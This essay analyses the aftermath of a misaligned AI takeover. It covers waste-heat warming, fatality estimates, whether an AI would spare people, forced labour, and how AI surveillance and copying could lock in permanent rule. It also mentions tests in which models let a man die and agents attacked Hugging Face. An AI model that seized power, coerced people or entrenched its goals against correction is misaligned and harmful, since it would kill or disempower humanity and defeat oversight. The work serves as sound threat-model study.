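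The obstacles that RAND found would mainly hinder an AI that attacked before it had taken control. They make a sudden extinction less likely but would give little protection after a complete and lasting takeover. An AI that governed only most of the world might still face opponents with their own weapons and power stations. If nobody could resist, people's survival would depend almost entirely on the AI's goals, not its physical abilities.

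### Death as a side effect of industry

Minsky's hypothetical theorem-proving machine destroys humanity without aiming to. Similarly, Soares expects that AI systems that have a use for more computers and do not care about people would, by default, make the planet uninhabitable. If so, RAND's first requirement for extinction, that the AI aim to cause it, would be unnecessary.

Heat is the easiest part of this claim to check. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however efficient they are. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated what this would do to a planet whose energy use kept growing, in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. The effect is tiny at present. Humanity uses about 2×10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre.

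The Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight. Waste heat equal to a tenth of that, or 1.2×10^16 watts, would be 600 times humanity's present energy use. Energy use would have to double slightly more than nine times to reach that level, since nine doublings multiply it by 512.

The planet would warm until it gave off as much energy as it took in. The energy that it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T, measured from absolute zero, so 10% more heat requires

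warming = T × (1.1^(1/4) − 1) ≈ 0.024 × T

The Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, which gives a warming of 6.9 °C. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at about 255 kelvin, which gives 6.1 °C. The warming is therefore roughly 6 to 7 °C. The same formula, with 288 kelvin, gives the following results for other amounts of heat.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings from today's energy use | Warming before feedbacks |
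|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 9.2 | 6.9 °C |
| 50% | 11.6 | 31 °C |
| 100% | 12.6 | 54 °C |

A warming of 7 °C would be a disaster for farming and would make some hot regions extremely dangerous, but people could probably still live in cooler ones. A warming of 54 °C, only about three and a third doublings away, would raise the average surface temperature to nearly 70 °C.

At 2% annual growth, energy use would take about 320 years to reach the 10% level. Balbi and Lingam found that even 1% annual growth could make a planet like the Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. A robot economy that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled it every year would reach 10% in a little over nine years and 100% within another four years.

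The formula spreads the heat evenly over the planet and gives only the final temperature, though the oceans would delay the warming. It also leaves out feedbacks, which would probably make the true warming greater. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground or sea that absorbs more sunlight. When Balbi and Lingam applied their formula to projected waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

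The example also requires a source of energy that would not otherwise have heated the surface. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas would last only weeks at 600 times today's energy use, so the AI would need an immense amount of nuclear power, probably from fusion. Nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. The projected fast growth could stop for lack of energy, or much earlier for lack of metals or factories.

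Solar power would change the result because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. Panels add heat mainly by reflecting less light than the surface they cover. If the planet reflects 30% of sunlight and the panels reflect 10%, the extra heating under Balbi and Lingam's formula is about 22% of the power the panels absorb.

But large solar farms would also threaten people by taking up farmland. To supply 1.2×10^16 watts of electricity at 25% efficiency, panels would have to absorb 4.8×10^16 watts of sunlight, which is more than falls on all the land on Earth. An AI that covered the fields with panels would starve people whether or not the planet became too hot. The same could happen with nuclear power if factories took over enough farmland.

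Industry in space could avoid both problems. Machines in orbit or on other planets would radiate their heat into space. An AI that wanted vast amounts of energy would also have good reason to leave, because the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Power beamed back to the Earth would still end up as heat here, and collectors in space could do harm by blocking sunlight, unless the AI chose to leave a gap for the Earth. By the same formula, losing a tenth of our sunlight would cool the planet by about 7.5 °C before feedbacks, which is more than most estimates of the cooling at the height of the last ice age.

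## Whether an AI in control would let people live

An AI that collected almost all the Sun's light could leave the Earth in daylight by giving up less than a billionth of that light. Keeping people alive would take a similarly small share of such an AI's resources, so their survival after a takeover might depend on whether the AI had even a slight reason to keep them alive.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He estimates that, on average, about half of the people alive at the time would die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but they break the question into parts that others can dispute separately.

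He defines "death" and "extinction" in unusual ways. "Death" includes changing someone against their will into a very different person, and copying someone's brain into a computer if they would object even after thinking it over. "Extinction" includes any extinction that the takeover causes within 300 years, so some of the cases he counts would be too slow to be mass death.

### Three causes of death

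An AI might kill people to gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks a weak AI has more reason to do this than a strong one, because people are a greater threat to it. Failed attempts by other AIs to take power could also kill many people. But killing provokes resistance and loses the AI its human allies. Greenblatt argues that mass killing would not have helped the AIs in *AI 2027* at any stage, because they could gain power steadily without it.

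Greenblatt finds human coups somewhat reassuring because they usually kill only a small part of the population. Several readers objected that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, while an AI may not. The objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that an AI would benefit from killing people. For example, an AI that could take control by killing 30% of people would still need a reason to kill 90%.

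Industrial expansion could kill people without fighting, as in the waste-heat example. Greenblatt agrees with the pessimists that everyone would die if an AI had full power and no reason to keep people alive.

An AI might also actively want to kill or alter people. People feature heavily in its training, so it could acquire strange preferences about them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the humans alive at the time. He also mentions that an AI could harm people to threaten someone who cares about them.

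### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt is hopeful mainly because he thinks keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building.

The delay would reduce the resources the AI could ever use, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. This happens over billions of years, so waiting a year would lose something like one part in several billion of the total. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would reduce the total by well under a billionth. Leaving the Earth's environment intact would reduce it by more, though probably still by less than a billionth. Keeping people only as computer simulations of their brains might reduce it by a trillionth.

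An AI could overthrow humanity and still care about people far more than it must to spare them. By the earlier inequality, p − m > c, an AI that is certain to succeed and can achieve only 1% of its goal by cooperating will seize power whenever m, the weight it gives to the harm, is below 0.99. Once it has won, it needs to value people's survival at only about 0.000000001 on the same scale to spare them.

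Greenblatt gives three exceptions, in which slight concern would not be enough.

One is impatience. If an AI valued next year's results 10% less than this year's, a month's delay would reduce the value of its results by almost 0.9%, which is nearly nine million times a billionth. Greenblatt points out that an impatient AI would also have less reason to attempt a takeover that takes years, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

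Competition between AIs could have the same effect. Suppose two AIs each run a robot economy that doubles every year, and one of them pauses for a month to protect people. Its rival's economy would then be about 6% larger. If the economies double every month, the rival's would be twice as large. Even then, both AIs would lose almost nothing if they agreed to pause together, but each would have to trust the other.

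The last exception is neglect, in which an AI cares very slightly about people but never acts on that concern. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations rarely act well on extremely small priorities unrelated to their main work. An AI running a planet's industry might be better placed to do so, and he thinks such neglect is plausible but unlikely.

Slight concern for people would do little to prevent the other two causes of death. During a takeover, sparing people could make the takeover fail, and an AI that wanted people dead would need a stronger reason to spare them.

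### Greenblatt's arithmetic

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that an AI in control would care at least slightly about people, and about a 20% chance that slight concern would not be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. That gives 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly a 70% chance that slight concern protects people. He lowers the 20% to 15% because some AIs might care much more than slightly, and he also allows for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. With both adjustments, he arrives at about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

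| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die, and some deaths in milder cases |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| Winning or keeping power | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including the cases of extinction |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people who die is

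0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He does not show how he reached the 35%, but combining the deaths short of extinction from all three causes gives about 36%, so his figures are consistent. The result is an average over very different outcomes, so it does not mean that about four billion deaths is the most likely outcome.

Much of the 85% comes from trade with distant civilisations, which is the most speculative part of the argument. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who would offer it something in exchange for living humans. It might also reason that civilisations it can never contact would reward AIs that spare their makers, and spare humans for that reason, which is an example of acausal trade. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that an AI would care enough without trade, and a 75% chance that trade would supply a motive if the AI took such reasoning seriously and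 nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those two chances were independent and both conditions held, at least one motive would be present 84% of the time, but he agrees that they are correlated. Other readers replied that the highest bidder might prefer humans in storage or in a zoo. Nobody knows whether there are aliens to trade with or what they would trade for.

A reader commenting on Redwood Research's copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions but could not put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about people above 10 to 15%. The reader put the chance of it learning such concern in training at only about 1%, because any training good enough to produce that concern would probably have prevented the takeover.

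To see how much depends on this, let q be the chance of slight concern. Suppose that an AI without it kills everyone if it expands quickly, and that Greenblatt's allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly cuts that risk by a tenth, as it does in his own figures. The chance of extinction from industrial expansion is then 0.9 × (1 − q). If his figures for the other two causes stay the same, and the causes are independent, the total chance of extinction is

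1 − [1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)] × 0.96 × 0.95

For q = 0.20, industrial expansion alone has a 72% chance of killing everyone, and the total chance is 1 − 0.28 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 74%. The last column below also assumes that "a large share" of people dying means 70% of them, as his figures imply.

| Chance of slight concern | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 21% | 50% |
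| 35% (his later estimate without trade) | 62% | 76% |
| 20% | 74% | 83% |
| 10% (near the Redwood reader's estimate) | 83% | 89% |

The first row is close to Greenblatt's results of 25% and 50%, so the simplification does not distort them much. Under the milder assumption that only 15 of every 25 industrial disasters kill everyone, as in his estimate, a q of 20% would give about a 50% chance of extinction and 78% expected deaths. On either assumption, someone can accept everything else Greenblatt writes and still expect most people to die.

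He has also revised his own estimates. In comments on an earlier essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that an AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut it to 20%. After publishing his notes, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%.

### The case that an AI would not spare people

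*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) is about an AI that does not care about people at all. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for energy, and if it took the Sun's light for itself, the Earth would freeze. Plenty of energy elsewhere would not protect us, because the AI could take that as well. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to eliminate people than to guard against this forever.

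These reasons are not equally strong. By Soares's own rough estimate, burning everything that grows on a patch of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. This one-time gain would matter only to an AI that cares about nothing it would destroy. On guarding against a rival, one participant in the discussion replied that several superintelligent police officers for every human being would still use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

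In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the size of space would not by itself keep people safe. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire, is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford to. He might spend it on something he wanted, but his wanting it would explain the spending far better than his wealth would.

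Yudkowsky also does not think people could keep themselves safe by working for the AI. The economic result that two countries can both gain from trade, even if one is better at producing everything, assumes that the weaker side goes on existing. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth their feed. To be worth keeping alive, people would have to produce more with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could, which Yudkowsky finds very unlikely.

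He also doubts that AIs would be content with little, because a company whose AI left to run on a single solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. Greenblatt partly agrees, because one ambitious AI could expand even if the others didn't want to, unless they stopped it.

An AI could let people live with little sacrifice, but that alone gives it no reason to do so. Greenblatt agrees, which is why his estimate depends heavily on the 85% figure.

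### Soares and Christiano on slight concern

Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that would survive as it grew more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human goals. Paul Christiano replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, not 99%. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more than that on protecting nature, honouring gods they don't believe in or treating fictional characters well. He knew of no believable account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI lacked even this much concern.

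He thought people were more likely to die for other reasons. AIs fighting each other might need to grow fast or seize what people had, even if a few days' delay would make almost no difference to AIs as a whole. A weak AI might make threats and carry them out. An AI might also have other plans for the Earth, or dislike people.

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argued that a broad concern for other beings is a human value that AIs would not automatically share. Christiano replied in the comments that humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and that they care slightly about weaker creatures getting what they want. He saw no reason to expect AIs to have a million times less of this concern, since they learn from human writing and are rewarded for treating people well.

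Soares doubted that humans care about other creatures in a way that reliably respects those creatures' own wishes. He might spend $5 to satisfy the wishes of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship. People who love nature might similarly remove its parasites. An AI could therefore "care" about people and still replace them with an improved version.

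In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die, or it might count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. They give these as examples of the many ways an AI could care slightly, most of which they think would turn out badly for us.

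Christiano thought this made ordinary kindness sound stranger than it is. If you try to help some creatures and they hate what you propose, you try something else. An AI would not need a perfect theory of human wellbeing to notice that people do not want to die. Soares answered that people might accept each of a series of small changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep the people who already exist and warp them, but he committed only to a chance of at least one in a thousand.

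Another participant objected that if an AI could have a trace of kindness, it could also have a trace of cruelty, such as a taste for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano replied that he was arguing only against the idea that an AI would be completely indifferent. This limits his argument, because an AI could satisfy a small wish to harm people with as few resources as a small wish to help them.

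Christiano seems right that nobody can be 99% sure from the present evidence that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. But the example of one kind species doesn't justify the 85% figure either, and humans have wiped out many species that they could have spared with little sacrifice. The tests described earlier don't settle the question, because the models that let a fictional man die and the agents that attacked Hugging Face put a goal ahead of people or rules when the goal itself seemed to be at stake. Those choices don't show what an AI would do if sparing people meant giving up a billionth of what it wanted.

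The two men also disagreed less about the stakes than their tone suggests. Soares cares mainly about the fate of the rest of the universe, and Christiano considers takeover a grave danger whether it has a 10% or a 90% chance of killing billions. But one participant pointed out that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so the difference between a 50% and a 99% chance of being killed is important to them.

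### Would an AI give up a galaxy?

If an AI controls immense resources, even a billionth of them is a great deal. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* supposed that an AI could reach a billion galaxies and would have to give up one of them to spare the Earth. That galaxy would contain around a hundred billion stars, which the AI could use for something it values more than people.

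Let R be the number of galaxies the AI could reach, d the share it would lose by sparing people, and v the value it places on their survival, measured in galaxies. An AI that adds up the value of everything it gets will spare people only if

v > d × R

With the reader's figures, v has to be more than one galaxy. If the AI could reach twice as many galaxies, the same proportional loss would be two galaxies, so v would have to be more than two. The reader compared this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Unless he also wants variety, he spends his whole budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

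Suppose instead that the AI sets aside a fixed share s of whatever it has for beings that already exist. It will spare people if

s > d

R no longer appears, so the AI's growing wealth does not make people any less safe. Greenblatt meant concern of this second kind. He added that an AI might simply care about how it treats existing beings, as well as about how matter ends up arranged, so its concern need not come from a taste for variety or from losing interest in extra galaxies. He suggested that even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when leaving them alone meant giving up so little.

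His critics thought this described humans better than trained AI systems. One thought it especially unlikely to persist in a superintelligence, because a general insensitivity to large numbers would damage many of the system's other abilities. Greenblatt replied that it wasn't obvious to him that an advanced mind would care only about the final arrangement of matter and value every extra galaxy equally.

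The second inequality can also fail. Another reader suggested that an AI might have the same slight concern for a vast number of things. If it divided a tenth of its resources equally among ten billion such things, each would get one part in a hundred billion of its resources, which is too little if sparing people takes a billionth.

The dispute is about what values training produces. Researchers could look for early evidence by giving a model choices in which harming bystanders brings larger and larger gains, and checking whether it eventually agrees to cause the harm. A model that did would resemble the reader's shopper, while one that kept refusing would fit Greenblatt's account better, although it might behave differently after a real takeover.

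### Few deaths or extinction

The writer John Clark Levin thinks either relatively few people would die or nearly everyone would, and that an outcome in between is unlikely. His main reason is that people would resist desperately if they saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans. Either they would win, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without violence, but too little to prevent the deaths afterwards.

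He also argues that societies hold out against a disaster until their defences fail, and then lose people very quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are full, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. Similarly, most plane accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Finally, he expects that a rogue AI might behave irrationally, as present models sometimes do, and kill people even against its own interests.

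While people can still fight, resistance is a good reason to expect fewer outcomes in which only part of humanity dies. It matters much less after the kind of takeover Greenblatt assumes, in which AIs already hold effectively all power. People might then see the danger but be unable to act, so an AI that cared about them only weakly or carelessly could let billions die and shelter the rest. The comparison with plane crashes is also doubtful, because everyone on a plane hits the ground together, whereas people are spread across the world. Great plagues and wars have often killed a large minority.

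Across futures with and without a takeover, Levin gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

Much of the gap between Levin's 89% and Greenblatt's 50% could come from what each of them counts as a takeover. Levin does not show his calculation, but we can reproduce his result by counting as takeovers only the 37% of futures in which more than 1% of people die. If half the population dies in the middle group, the average share of people killed is (29 + 4)/37, or 89%. Greenblatt's 50% also includes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 20 points of Levin's remaining 63%, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to about 33/57, or 58%.

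## What would become of the survivors

How an AI treated the people who survived its takeover would depend largely on why it had spared them. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people: their labour could serve its goals, and people free to act might switch it off or build a rival. He also distinguishes three kinds of loss. People suffer domination when an AI holds illegitimate power over what they do, incapacitation when they lose the means to build a good life from day to day, and disenfranchisement when they lose influence over how civilisation develops. Forced labourers would suffer all three, while a rich and healthy population might suffer only disenfranchisement.

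### Four conditions

| Condition | What the AI gets | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Forced or induced labour | Work that machines cannot yet do | Enough food and health to go on working |
| Confinement of a small population | A cheap way to keep the species in existence | Their lives, in a place the AI has chosen |
| Protection without self-government | Safety from human weapons and rival AIs | Most of private life |
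| Freedom on Earth with no say beyond it | Nearly everything else in the universe | Control of their own societies |

Forced labour and confinement are forms of subjugation, while freedom on Earth is closer to comfortable disempowerment. A protected population could be subjugated or comfortably disempowered, depending on what happened to people who broke the rules.

Confinement is possible because an AI could spare humanity without sparing eight billion people. If it wanted only to preserve the species, a few thousand people in a shelter might be enough. One participant in the discussion of an online essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, described an option that would take even fewer resources, in which the AI lets everyone die and later recreates humanity from genetic data and internet archives. That might satisfy an AI with a slight concern for humanity in the abstract.

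An AI might need to place few restrictions on people to protect itself. Bales notes that governments already keep some technologies from private citizens, and an AI could do the same with advanced chips and dangerous weapons while people farmed, married and travelled as they liked. But he thinks an AI with an open-ended goal would be harsher. A system with the goal of making as much money as possible, for ever, might treat even slight interference as a threat, whereas one that only has to advise on a share purchase within the next minute has little reason to restrict what people do next year. Bales leaves open which kind of goal AI systems will have, but a system that had taken over the world would more probably have an open-ended one.

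*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts something like the fourth condition. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of being useful to people. A superintelligence with mature technology would have no use for people, so it wouldn't have that reason to mistreat them, and giving them a good life would take very few resources. The essay assumes that the AI cares at least slightly about people and has no wish to harm them.

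A reader objected that the balance was very fragile, because people would die out if the AI valued them a little less, and it would share power with them if it valued them a little more. But the gap between those two outcomes may be large. By Greenblatt's estimate, sparing people would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. If real power-sharing took a hundredth, the AI's concern for people could vary by a factor of ten million and still leave them safe but powerless.

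### What human labour would be worth

The economic result about trade that Yudkowsky discussed is called comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 parts or repair 10 cables, while a person can make 2 parts or repair 1 cable. The machine gives up 10 parts for each cable it repairs, while the person gives up only 2. If the person repairs cables for the machine in exchange for 6 parts each, the machine gives up 4 fewer parts per repair, and the person gets 6 parts an hour instead of making 2.

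However, there is a limit to what the person can charge. The machine could do the same repair in six minutes, so nobody will pay a person more for it than six minutes of machine time would cost. Let h and m be the number of repairs that a person and a machine can do in an hour, and k the cost of an hour of machine time. Then

wage ≤ (h/m) × k

In this example, an hour of human work can earn at most a tenth of the cost of a machine hour. Suppose a person works ten hours a day and needs $10 a day for food and the use of some land.

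| Cost of a machine hour | Most a person can earn in a day | Left after food and land |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $0 |
| $5 | $5 | −$5 |
| $0.50 | $0.50 | −$9.50 |

The comparative advantage is the same in every row, and the person is always better off trading than not, but in the last two rows they still can't live on the proceeds.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considers AI that can do every kind of work, including physical work. In an economy that relies on human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die or leave and the shortage pushes wages back up. If machines can replace every worker, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine, even if that is below subsistence. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

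*AGI will not make labor worthless* defends the more hopeful view. It argues that there is work for less skilled people because a highly skilled person can't work on an assembly line and teach at a university at the same time, and that human-level AIs would face similar constraints. In the formula, this means k will stay high because machine time will stay scarce. That is plausible while chips are in short supply, but much less plausible once machines can build more machines, since k would then fall towards the cost of making and running another one.

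Barnett also considers what happens when machines, factories and technology all grow together. He adds land to a standard formula for economic output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human or machine), K is capital such as factories, and W is land, which investment cannot increase. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of n while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c). With c = 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves the wage.

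One doubling of A would cancel that out, so land would push wages down slowly. Barnett accepts that wages could rise for many years after such AI arrived. He expects them to fall eventually because technology cannot improve for ever. Even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't produce those figures.

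He stresses that he is writing about wages, not welfare, since people could live on dividends, state benefits or charity. After a takeover, though, the AI could cancel the dividends and would have replaced the state. People who could no longer earn a living would depend on its willingness to support them.

### When enslavement would pay

Let v be the value of a person's work per day, s the cost of keeping that person alive, and g the cost of guarding them and repairing whatever they sabotage. Let w be the daily wage for which people would do the same work willingly. An AI gains from forced labour only if

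s + g < v and s + g < w

If s + g is above v, forced labour costs more than it produces. If s + g is above w, paying people is cheaper than forcing them. Suppose guarding costs $5 a day in the earlier example, so that a forced worker costs $15. When a machine hour costs $20, the worker produces $20 worth of work, and the AI gains $5 a day by using force if people would demand more than $15 in wages. When a machine hour costs less than $15, forced labour loses money, although a free worker could still just about earn a living.

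The gain could be much larger if machines could not do the job. An AI might be able to break into any computer network and still need people to splice cables, and one repair that kept a data centre running could be worth a great deal to it. But workers it needed that badly could also do it serious damage by stopping work or cutting the cable, so g would be high as well.

Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from their labour or to be threatened by them. He is not sure it exists, because any system able to control humanity might have no use for human workers. The uneven progress of AI makes the zone more likely to exist.

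He also doubts that force would be the best method, because people would retaliate, perhaps with the help of weaker AIs or the ruler's rivals, and trade might secure both their labour and their cooperation. These objections would be much weaker after a complete takeover, but an AI that controlled all the food would hardly need guards, because people would have to accept whatever work and pay it offered. Labour of this kind seems more likely than slavery with chains and overseers, though it might be little better for the workers.

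Either arrangement would probably be temporary. An AI that depended on human labor would have good reason to have people build robots, because each robot would make it less dependent on workers who might turn against it. Once it no longer needed people, it might leave them alone, but it would also have one less reason to keep them alive.

### Stock's willing servants

The biophysicist Gregory Stock thinks an AI could get all the labour it wanted without forcing anyone. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, he imagines a not very bright AI planning to turn people into its minions. It would have them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare earths, carry phones that record what they say, and put AI in charge of their weapons, while believing it was all their own idea. Stock points out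 that people are already doing these things, and asks why an AI would get rid of such cheap and devoted servants.

Stock does not believe the doomsday scenarios he is answering. Mindplex's *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), a review of a draft of the book, calls its outlook "refreshingly optimistic". His observation is good evidence that an AI could get a lot of work out of people without enslaving them. But people build data centres because they expect to profit from them, and could stop if they changed their minds.

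The imaginary AI leaves mining to people because it is "too messy for robots". Later in the extract, Stock supposes that the AI wants to be rid of people after all. It waits a hundred years while they mass-produce robots to run the factories and do everything that humans now do. Then it switches itself off, and the world goes dark. Its human servants would have been redundant for years by then.

Robot labour could become cheap. A humanoid robot that costs $30,000, lasts three years and works 18 hours a day would work about 19,700 hours, at roughly $1.50 an hour plus electricity and repairs. A participant in the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless* imagined factories making 100 million such robots a year, slightly more than the number of cars they make now. If the robots worked at human speed, each year's production would add as many working hours as about 300 million people,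 or a twelfth of the world's workforce.

The robots' abilities matter more than their price, because an AI would need skilled repairs as well as cheap lifting and carrying. If self-sufficient AI arrives within 5 to 10 years, which Cotra considers plausible, the reason Stock gives for keeping people would last a decade at most.

Stock also thinks AI would rather live in space, because it does best in a cold vacuum and "abhors water". If so, it might leave the Earth to us. But its first mines and factories would be here, and computers are harder to cool in a vacuum, where they can lose heat only by radiating it.

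### What could make the condition permanent

Human tyrannies often end because the ruler dies, the soldiers change sides or a foreign army arrives. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI able to do any human job at least as well and as cheaply could remove all these weaknesses. An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could then pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible but do not estimate how likely it is.

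East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180, and any of them could lose faith in the regime. AI agents could watch everyone and would not need to be recruited from the population they watched. Finnveden and colleagues found that in 2022 about $10 an hour would rent at least roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. At that price, a full-time watcher for each of 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion a year, around six times world economic output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slow end of that range would cut the annual cost to $20 trillion, and one decade at the fast end would cut it to $2.4 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, since the regime would mainly have to stop people from building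 weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power or escaping into space.

An AI ruler would not grow old. The economist Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Immortality would therefore do little to prolong an AI's rule unless it could also prevent coups and invasions.

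Copying would protect the ruler's goals from accidental damage. Suppose a system stores three copies of an instruction, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error, and follows the majority. The chance that at least two copies are wrong is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about one in a hundred million. The regime could also store a complete AI mind, restart it from that copy for each difficult case, and ask it what it would have decided originally.

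Foreign countries can undermine a tyranny without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a worldwide regime, nobody could make that comparison or flee across a border, and no outside army could help a rebellion.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the founders have learned how to give AI systems the goals they want, though their argument requires only human-level AI. They set aside whether a regime could be this stable after misaligned AI had taken over. Their argument applies to a misaligned AI ruler only if it can keep its own agents loyal. It could use exact copies of itself as agents, and without serious competitors it would not need to risk building a smarter successor.

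### How such a regime could end

Copying preserves a program exactly, but a program that learns can still change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI systems often, having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and asking several copies to judge the same case after hearing the facts in a different order. These methods work well against random drift but much less well against a flaw that every copy shares, since all the copies could reach the same unwelcome conclusion. A ruler determined enough to keep its goals from changing could ban philosophy or halt technological progress, which would also limit what its subjects were allowed to think and invent.

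AIs might also fight each other. If each copy of an AI cares about its own continued existence, the copies have something to fight over, and two AIs that divided the world between them might later go to war. People could gain if one side wanted their help, or they could die in the fighting.

Accidents would probably threaten the subjects more than the ruler. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or its prospects. An AI with nuclear power could keep running through years of darkness after an asteroid impact, while people would starve unless the AI had stored food for them. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about cybersecurity, because one hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. A regime that ran the same software everywhere would be especially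 vulnerable to this.

To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million. Nobody can show that a real institution would be that reliable. But even a far less stable regime would trap most of its subjects for life. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have about an even chance of collapsing within 700 years, but a child born under it who lived to 80 would have a 92% chance of never seeing it fall. Its collapse might not free anyone, since another AI could take over.

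### Is comfortable disempowerment a catastrophe?

Bostrom counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it permanently and drastically destroys the potential for desirable future development, even if nobody dies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* applies this kind of reasoning to people who live well under AI rule. Humanity would get a tiny part of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach. This would not make anyone's life unpleasant, but it would limit how long a civilisation could last and how far its members could develop. People who hoped to become as capable as the ruling AIs would never have the resources. The essay argues that humanity would do better to wait, even a thousand years, than to accept such a small share within a decade. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also predicts that a takeover would make the future much less good, even without extinction.

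Barnett disagrees about what is lost. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he considers a worse case, in which AI replaces humanity altogether. He calls this an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but a "catastrophe of replacement" rather than an astronomical one, because an AI civilisation could still spread across the universe. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he describes the preference for human values over AI values as largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view, and sees value in satisfying the AIs' preferences for their own sake.

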